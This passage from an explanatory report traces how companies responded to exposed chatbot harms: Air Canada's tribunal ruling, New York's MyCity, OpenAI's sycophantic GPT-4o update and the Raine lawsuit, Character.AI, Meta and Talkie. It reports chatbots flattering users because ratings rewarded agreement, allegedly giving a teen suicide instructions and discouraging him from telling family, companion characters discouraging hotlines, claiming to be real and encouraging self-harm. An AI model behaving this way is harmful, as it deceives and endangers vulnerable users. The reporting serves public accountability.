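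He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

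Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another, or how they would know which part was right. On 14 February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

His reasoning counts against any deployer that relies on telling users to double-check. But the decision doesn't mention a warning like the one New York put on its chatbot, so it leaves open whether a prominent disclaimer would have protected the airline. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, raised the same doubt in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. To win, a customer has to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, which gets harder if everyone knows such systems make mistakes.

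Despite its fame, the case also provides limited evidence about generative AI. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and no supplier took part in the case. The chatbot may have given a prewritten answer that nobody had updated.

The ruling matters to other deployers because it makes the organisation the customer dealt with pay first. The litigator Meghan Bridges told National Magazine that this organisation could try to pass the cost on by bringing the developer into the case. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to someone who never bought anything from it, and a developer would probably answer that the deployer had trained the system badly. Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons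 compared this to an employer who blames a staffing agency for a bad temp while the agency blames the employer's training. NEDA and Cass had already had much the same argument.

There is little documentation of what Air Canada did to the chatbot. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, one of its representatives admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the answer. The decision doesn't show whether it made the update. After the ruling, Ars Technica found no chatbot support on the airline's website. Air Canada said it would comply with the order and considered the matter closed, but it didn't respond when asked if the chatbot was still in use.

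So the chatbot seems to have disappeared within days or weeks of the exposure, and possibly well before it. The airline never confirmed that it had withdrawn the chatbot, which its chief information officer had described in 2023 as an "experiment". The airline may have ended it for other reasons, so there is too little evidence to credit the tribunal.

### Why New York held on so long

| Deployer and product | Exposure | First change | Last known state |
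|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA's Tessa | 29 May 2023 | Offline by 31 May 2023 | Still offline in 2024 |
| New York's MyCity chatbot | 29 March 2024 | New disclaimers by 2 April 2024 | Offline by 4 February 2026 |
| Air Canada's chatbot | 14 February 2024 | Absent from the website that month, date of removal unknown | Removal unconfirmed |
| FoloToy's Kumma | 13 November 2025 | OpenAI suspended access by 14 November | On sale again from 24 November |

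Part of the difference is who might get hurt. The danger of giving diet tips to people with eating disorders or sexual role-play to children is obvious, and neither could be defended publicly for long. New York's chatbot also made serious errors, but reporters had found only bad answers, not shopkeepers who had been fined for acting on them. Andrew Rigie of the NYC Hospitality Alliance said he had heard from business owners who were perplexed by the chatbot, a much less serious harm.

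The deployers also had different things to lose. NEDA exists to help people with eating disorders, so Tessa's advice undermined the charity's purpose for as long as the chatbot stayed online. FoloToy needed parents to buy its toys. New York's businesses can't choose another city's regulations, and taxes funded the city's chatbot regardless of whether people liked it. The chatbot received about 35 questions a day, so few people would have noticed that it was bad or missed it if the city had shut it down.

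No one outside City Hall could force the city to act. The Comptroller could publish an audit, but the technology office could reject all of it. Microsoft could presumably have cut the city off, as OpenAI did FoloToy, but it had less reason to. OpenAI had clear grounds because FoloToy had broken a written rule about minors, whereas a chatbot that misstates the minimum wage mostly hurts its supplier's reputation. A large city is also a more valuable customer than a small toy company. We can only guess how much that influenced Microsoft, because the terms of its deal with the city were unclear even to the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that testified to the City Council about MyCity's contractors.

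Public bodies can withdraw technology that fails. In 2023 Adams stationed a 400-pound security robot in the Times Square subway station, and the city retired it after about five months. Allen notes that it couldn't use stairs and that commuters never saw it do anything. The robot embarrassed the mayor every day, while the chatbot did so only when somebody wrote about it. Other cities had avoided the chatbot's problems from the start. Los Angeles, for example, curated the content of its chatbots and didn't use large language models, which is close to how Tessa worked before Cass upgraded it.

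Private companies can be just as stubborn, as Google's handling of AI Overviews shows, but in New York the decision belonged to a politician who had presented the chatbot as proof of his enthusiasm for AI. Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", and shutting it down would have meant admitting he had been wrong. His successor, Mamdani, could use it as a convenient example of Adams's waste.

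Mamdani's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said that a member of his transition team had seen The Markup's articles and shown them to him as a possible way to save money. Companies rarely reveal how a news story led to a decision, so this is an unusually clear link between an exposure and a withdrawal, although it took an election for the withdrawal to happen.

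## ChatGPT: a flattering model reversed in days, protections for users in crisis built over months

In April 2025 OpenAI completed an update that made ChatGPT, then used by 500 million people a week, excessively flattering. It replaced the model within four days, whereas New York City took 22 months to withdraw its little-used chatbot. OpenAI could act that quickly because it still had the earlier version.

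In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had no safe earlier version of ChatGPT to return to. Over the following year, it added protections for teenagers and people in crisis one at a time. In October 2026, a watchdog group still urged the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

### The flattering update of April 2025

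OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints followed right away. ChatGPT told one user, who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, that the plan "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT also wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

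By Sunday OpenAI had decided to restore the old model. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, then spent about 24 hours on the rollback, because a faster switch could have destabilised the service. The stopgap came two days after OpenAI had finished releasing the update, and the rollback was complete four days after the release.

On 29 April, OpenAI first explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how such feedback changes a model. In one stage of training, the model answers a request, several reward signals score the answer, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the new signal from users' ratings rewarded agreement. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations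 sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the usual term for this behaviour, although its written rules for the model discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied partly on a trial that gave a small share of users the new version. They liked it, and according to four employees they were also more likely to come back every day, which helped this version beat the other candidates. But a trial that measures approval can't show whether users approve because the model flatters them.

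Accounts differ on how much the staff noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the missing test matters less than OpenAI suggested, because its own specialists had already identified the problem and been overruled.

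OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether it publishes the announcements, but they can't see whether testers' misgivings now stop a release.

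The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Users were left with a milder form of the same fault until August, when GPT-5 replaced the restored model as the default.

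That summer OpenAI also removed an option that let search engines index conversations users had chosen to share, soon after the press reported on it. This was even easier to fix because the fault was in a sharing setting, so OpenAI didn't have to change the model. Removing the option stops new conversations from becoming searchable, but OpenAI can't take back what people have already read or copied.

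### Warnings before the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint in the AI Incident Database. By late autumn he was asking it about his mental health. His parents allege that he told it about suicidal thoughts in December, and that after an attempt in March it advised him on how to hide the marks. They say it sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, before his death in April 2025, gave him instructions for a method of suicide.

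Fortune (2025) reported from the lawsuit that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content, so the company could already detect such conversations automatically, but apparently nobody was assigned to act on the results. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

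Some OpenAI employees had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika was building artificial friends on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how that technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told The New York Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content, but that rule didn't address the problem Krueger had found.

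In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use it more. The safety researchers suggested reminding users to take a break during very long sessions. But some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months, according to the longer text of the Times investigation carried by the MIT Media Lab.

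In March 2025, the month the study came out, Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Outside groups also gave warnings. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* covered a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In response, OpenAI said its work was "ongoing". At the time, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, considered ChatGPT only a "moderate risk" for teenagers.

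### A year of added protections

OpenAI's immediate response to the lawsuit was only a statement, a post titled "Helping people when they need it most" that it published on 26 August 2025, after The New York Times reported the suit. Ars Technica examined the post in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

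| Date | Measure | Time since the statement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls for linked accounts | At most 5 weeks |
| October 2025 | Model update meant to recognise distress and calm the conversation | 5 to 9 weeks |
| January 2026 | Automatic estimation of users' ages announced | 4 to 5 months |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens announced | 357 days |
| 10 September 2026 | Alerts to parents about eating disorders begin | 380 days |

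OpenAI also began to route sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer.

Not every improvement resulted from the lawsuit. GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions, had come out earlier in August. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had described his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June. The parental controls look more like a response to the case, since they came within weeks and addressed a painful part of it, that the parents didn't know what their son was telling a chatbot.

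Independent evidence indicates that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that the new model was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. But Vasan said that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation, and long conversations were the problem in Raine's case. OpenAI answered that it had made "meaningful improvements" in handling them.

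It is hard to tell from OpenAI's own figures how much changed. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, Heidecke's team estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI had not been looking for such conversations early in the year, so there is no obvious earlier count to compare these estimates with. Some mental health professionals also told The New York Times that the company may be understating the risk, pointing to studies that suggest between 5% and 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

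### Users who wanted the old model back

Many users found GPT-5, the safer model, cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but brought GPT-4o back after users protested and retired it later. Anyone who returned to GPT-4o before then gave up the improvements that the Stanford and MIT researchers had measured.

In mid-October, less than two months after the lawsuit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax. Users would soon be able to choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one. Around the same time, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message.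 His message linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Offering a choice of personalities is reasonable in itself, and most people who want a warmer chatbot are in no danger from one. But the number of people who return each day had also counted in favour of the flattering April update, and six months later OpenAI was again treating that number as a goal. It had published no evidence that it could tell healthy attachment from unhealthy attachment.

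OpenAI faced opposing public pressures over GPT-4o. The people who missed the model were numerous, vocal and often paying customers. The model had harmed far fewer people, and some of them became known only through a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation. The five wrongful death suits OpenAI faced by November 2025 gave this smaller group some influence.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) promised stronger default protections for users aged 13 to 17, additional alerts for parents, and a chatbot that wouldn't encourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and settings that switches on when a user is, or seems to be, a minor. It doesn't use a separate model.

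Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, sent a large set of test messages from teenage accounts in the weeks before the launch and again afterwards. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense had no obvious financial reason to be harsh, since it takes money from OpenAI, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes. It also showed OpenAI a draft and made corrections.

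In testing, ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of suicide or self-harm, plans for extreme dieting, or sexual role-play. It told a tester posing as a 13-year-old that it would not help her hide her behaviour from her mother. The clinicians who reviewed its replies found much of the advice sound. This is a large change from what Raine's parents describe, and the testers confirmed it more than a year after the lawsuit.

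ChatGPT was less reliable at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Before the tests, three psychiatrists had picked out 201 messages that warranted a referral to a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| Share of the 201 replies that did this | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
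| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Headlines repeated the finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. But it had missed nearly as many before the launch. The referral rate fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies. Hotline mentions fell more, by roughly 20 replies. The drop was steepest for depression, from 63% of replies to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, hotline mentions fell from 88% to 77%, although the share of replies offering some kind of help stayed at 88%, below the 95% the institute requires.

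The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings didn't necessarily cause the decline. OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger data showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit disorder that didn't call for any. A total of all the hotlines displayed would include such mistakes, so a rise in that total doesn't show that more of the hotlines reached teenagers who needed them.

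After the launch, ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions. In the first round, almost every reply to a message that warranted a referral contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment, compared with 13% in the second round. The replies were about half as long, but their average reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth.

While a tester was posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two responses the user preferred. A person who is losing touch with reality is a poor judge of that, but OpenAI uses such comparisons to evaluate new versions. Favourable results from users had persuaded it to release the flattering update in April 2025.

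### Alerts that didn't arrive

Parents may care most about the alerts. A parent who links an account to a teenager's should get an email, text or phone notification when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation, and OpenAI aims to send it within an hour. The institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Its testers played four invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived.

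The institute received four alerts during its main tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after it. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of the testing on suicide and disordered eating. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT's systems sent no further alerts as testers continued to write about those subjects.

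The institute concluded from this that alerts depend more on a long history of worrying messages than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI said instead that accounts need about three hours after linking before alerts can work, and that most of the testing may have finished too early. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing the institute's draft, so parents could not have known about it either.

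Both explanations fit most of the results, because the accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. If so, the delay can't explain why those accounts produced no alert, but the institute didn't publish how many there were. Its own theory doesn't easily explain one of the alerts after the launch, dated 28 August, because that round of testing had begun only three days earlier, which left little time to build up a history. To decide between the explanations, someone would need to link an account, use it for a month of ordinary homework, and then disclose a crisis.

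OpenAI also has a reason to send alerts sparingly, because alerting an abusive parent could put a child in danger. The institute's testers posed as "Amara", an invented 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father, and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute nonetheless argues that other products do better. It says that mental health apps designed for teenagers produced a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Such apps serve far fewer people and presumably have staff to make the call.

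The two sides also disagreed about age estimation. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 messages, they wrote about middle school, puberty and locker combinations, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately looks for several signals, that this can take up to two weeks, and that some added protections apply in the meantime. The test was too short to prove that age estimation doesn't work, but it showed that a 13-year-old with a false birth date can spend at least a week without the full protections. The testers noticed no sign of the partial ones.

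Some of the other complaints were about design. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a child through homework without doing it for them. A teenager can turn this off by deleting one word from the message box. OpenAI said it intended this flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts. It is unlikely to have intended the same for Quiet Hours, when the app is supposed to shut down completely, but a teenager can end them by changing the phone's time zone.

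Common Sense's ratings of ChatGPT went from moderate risk before the lawsuit to high risk in October 2025 and unacceptable a year later. The institute made its tests much more demanding over the same period and warns against using the ratings to measure how the product changed. In between, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still judged them unacceptable for supporting teenagers with mental health problems.

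### The people who read dangerous conversations

Automatic detection helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

When reviewers find a dangerous conversation in time, the company still has to decide whether to tell anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a user described gun violence over several days, months before a deadly school shooting in Canada. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, but management decided against it. A spokesperson said that the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent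 risk of serious physical harm to others". The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had blocked the account, though a block doesn't warn anyone who might be in danger.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is just over two a day, for a service that OpenAI claims has more than a billion weekly users. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether it would now report a case like the Canadian one.

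OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would answer more cautiously when recent conversations contained warning signs. It planned to let ChatGPT end conversations that become fixated on violence. The changes were due to start within weeks. OpenAI was also working on stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18. These would apply even without signs of violent intent, but they depend on the age estimation that hadn't recognised a self-declared 13-year-old as a minor after a week.

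## Companion chatbots and minors: Character.AI, Meta and Talkie

Character.AI built its app for companionship from the start, unlike ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as an assistant and some teenagers confided in. Users talk to AI characters that play film heroes, celebrities, therapists or romantic partners, and for years anyone aged 13 or over could join. In November 2025, about 13 months after a mother sued over her son's death, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with the characters.

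In August 2025, Meta deleted rules that had allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children, after Reuters asked about them. About five months later, it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. Apple made the first change affecting the companion app Talkie when it removed the app from the App Store in November 2026.

eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, defines AI companions as chatbots marketed mainly as sources of friendship, emotional support, romance or relief from loneliness. Companies often engineer them to seem caring or intimate. This limits what a patch can do. A company can filter out sexual messages, but it can't filter out attachment without removing the thing it sells.

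### Character.AI's first fixes

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused his breakdown and death, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, whom Google had rehired that August.

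Character.AI immediately announced safety notices, including clearer reminders that the characters weren't real people and a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide hotline. Further changes followed over the next year.

| Date | Change for teenagers | Time since Garcia's suit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Safety notices | Announced at once |
| December 2024 | A separate, more restrictive model | About 2 months |
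| March 2025 | Reports to parents | About 5 months |
| November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | About 13 months |

Before the ban, none of these changes stopped a teenager from talking to a character for hours. The parental reports showed how long a child used the app and which characters they talked to, but not the messages.

The early pop-ups recommending a hotline were also much less useful if a companion the user trusted then argued against it. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters found many characters devoted to suicide. Some were described as having expertise in "suicide prevention" but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. When the reporters told one character that they wanted human help, it responded as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

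Characters could also contradict the reminders that they were fictional. *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter Uncovered, quotes a "therapist" on Character.AI insisting "I am real. I promise." NewsX reported that Andy Burrows, an online safety campaigner, called the warnings "nowhere near enough". Character.AI responded that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety and had introduced self-harm prevention tools and features for minors.

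Kentucky's attorney general has since produced messages that, if authentic, show serious failures after the first fixes. He sued Character.AI in January 2026, and previously redacted parts of the complaint became public that October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes some of the alleged messages, all from 2025. One character told a user worried about their weight to "starve yourself for a week or two". Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 somebody emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

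The complaint does not give the users' ages, though Kentucky alleges that some were children. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the teenage model failed or these users were talking to the adult version. In either case, the March email would mean that the company heard about such a message directly from a user months before the ban.

Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. That is mildly encouraging, but one reporter can't test all of the platform's many characters, and he doesn't say whether he tested as an adult or a teenager.

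### Causes of the ban

In September 2025, when Character.AI was still open to children aged 13 and over, ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) accused it of exposing them to sexual exploitation, manipulation and violence. ParentsTogether Action is a campaign group, so it set out to find harmful chats, but it did so on children's accounts, where the new protections should have been strongest. Two months later, the company banned open-ended chat for minors.

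When Character.AI announced the ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them even when content controls worked. This was a shift from the previous year's fixes, which had treated the problem as bad messages that better controls could catch.

Character.AI did not credit the lawsuits, but it had little reason to say publicly that they had influenced it. The timing suggests that they did bring about the smaller changes. The notices came with Garcia's case, and the teenage model came in December 2024, the same month as a second suit over young users' safety. Plaintiffs have also claimed that Character.AI's products encouraged teenagers towards violence against their own families, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

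Lawsuits alone then did not lead to a ban for most of a year. No court ordered one, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and others in January 2026, two months after the ban, without disclosing the terms. Because the ban came first, it can't simply have been a condition of the settlement, although Character.AI may have expected it to help in negotiations.

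More public officials became involved in the months before the ban. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 11 companies, including Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies. *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reported their warning that companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into several chatbot makers, and California passed a law on verifying users' ages, according to NewsX.

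None of this required Character.AI to exclude teenagers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The letter had no legal force either, though its signatories could sue, as Kentucky soon did. But I think the threat of official action explains the timing better than anything else, because a company can't settle with 44 states one at a time, as it can with families, while its product keeps generating new complaints.

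The effect of the press is harder to separate from the other causes. Garcia's suit reached most people through The New York Times. The attorneys general based their letter on Reuters and Wall Street Journal articles about Meta, so Character.AI came under pressure partly because journalists had exposed another company.

### Where the teenagers went

The ban counts as a policy change on the outcome scale because it is an age limit, but for a 16-year-old it was a withdrawal. Character.AI apologised to its teenage users for removing a key feature, and those who depended on it most had the most to lose. Their complaint was reasonable. Most had presumably come to no harm, many used the app to write stories with their favourite characters, and the company had told them for years that it was suitable for their age.

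In June 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that smaller competitors were capturing Character.AI's former users. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law had represented Garcia, called this "a race to the bottom". One platform collected no age data, so it couldn't confirm whether minors were taking part in its romantic or sexual role-play. Minh Luong, who developed the app OpenCharacter, said that developers had every incentive to keep people using their apps for longer.

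Nobody has counted how many teenagers switched to another app and how many stopped using companion chatbots. If most stopped, the ban did a lot of good. If most moved to a little-known app with weaker filters, the ban may have made some of them less safe and their conversations harder for journalists and regulators to discover.

### Bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost two years after Garcia sued. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allowed. The buyer in such a sale generally doesn't inherit the seller's liabilities, so people with claims against Character.AI would have to compete for the proceeds.

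Disney, which made the opening bid, will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owns, if the court approves. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, including the brand and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million, which is about $1.18 in cash per account.

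Together the two bids come to about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. Public exposure probably hurt the company through legal costs and the loss of teenage users, but Character.AI had lost its founders to Google before Garcia sued, and its kind of business was expensive to run. Its chatbot is also still operating, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that lawsuits can reliably drive a dangerous chatbot off the market.

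The sale created a new dispute over what would happen to users' private conversations. Smirks and Pangs had first offered $10 million, in an agreement signed on 16 November that depended on moving users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling the data. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's 48-page standard sale contract contained none of them.

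Character.AI replied that it wasn't selling data to a data buyer, and that the chats were moving with the platform so that users could keep their characters and histories. It said no accounts or data of under-18s would transfer. That exclusion covers only users the company knows are minors, so the account of a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and was never identified as a minor would presumably transfer with those of the adults.

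The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards. The ban's future will then depend on an owner that did not impose it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that companies can quietly abandon voluntary protections that get in the way of growth.

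### What Meta deleted and what it changed

Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta had called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" in an internal document on what its chatbots could say. Senator Josh Hawley quoted another passage from the document that purportedly allowed a chatbot to tell an eight-year-old that their body was "a work of art".

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them, before the public knew they existed. The company said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, but the document was itself the policy, and Meta had approved it. Perhaps the people who approved it hadn't read every example closely, which would still be a concerning failure, though a different one from deciding that such conversations were acceptable.

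We Got This Covered reported that Hawley opened an investigation and complained that Meta had changed its rules only after the content became public. Meta actually changed them when it learned that the content was about to become public. Hawley also demanded every version of the guidelines. This was a sensible request, because deleting a passage that permits something doesn't necessarily forbid it, and only a comparison of versions would show what Meta had put in place of the deleted passages.

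The deletion also does not change a model that is already running. The people who train and check a chatbot use standards like these to decide which answers to accept. A new standard affects users only once the company changes the chatbot to match it, so a 14-year-old could have had the same conversation the day after the deletion as the day before.

At the end of August, about two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also temporarily limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced parental controls, including a switch to turn off a teenager's private chats with AI characters, but did not plan to introduce them until the following year.

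In January 2026, before it had delivered those controls, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, Meta AI. The pause depended on Meta correctly identifying teenagers, but it was the strongest of these measures because it didn't rely on a model following its training or on parents finding the right settings.

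| Step | Date | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Passages deleted | By mid-August 2025 | The written rules |
| Retraining announced | End of August 2025 | The chatbots' replies to teenagers |
| Parental controls announced | October 2025 | Nothing until their introduction |
| Pause announced | January 2026 | Teenagers' access to AI characters |

Meta dropped its Instagram photo tool within three days but took about five months to announce this pause. The photo tool was a novelty, while AI characters were part of a plan to keep people on Meta's apps. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta therefore had a commercial reason to try every milder remedy before turning the characters off, even for one age group.

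The leak reported by Reuters also shaped Meta's response. It exposed an indefensible rule, which Meta could fix in minutes, but not how often the company's chatbots had actually flirted with children. Meta has never had to publish that figure, and without it, outsiders have no baseline for checking any progress Meta reports from the retraining.

### Talkie and Apple

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched Talkie in 2023 as an app where users can talk to AI characters or create their own. Many of the characters are romantic. The app had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

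In February 2024, Mozilla's *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024) warned that its reviewers had found "some pretty sketchy content" in the app and advised readers not to trust it with their privacy. Apple removed Talkie later that year over objectionable user-created material, but MiniMax released a new version in 2025.

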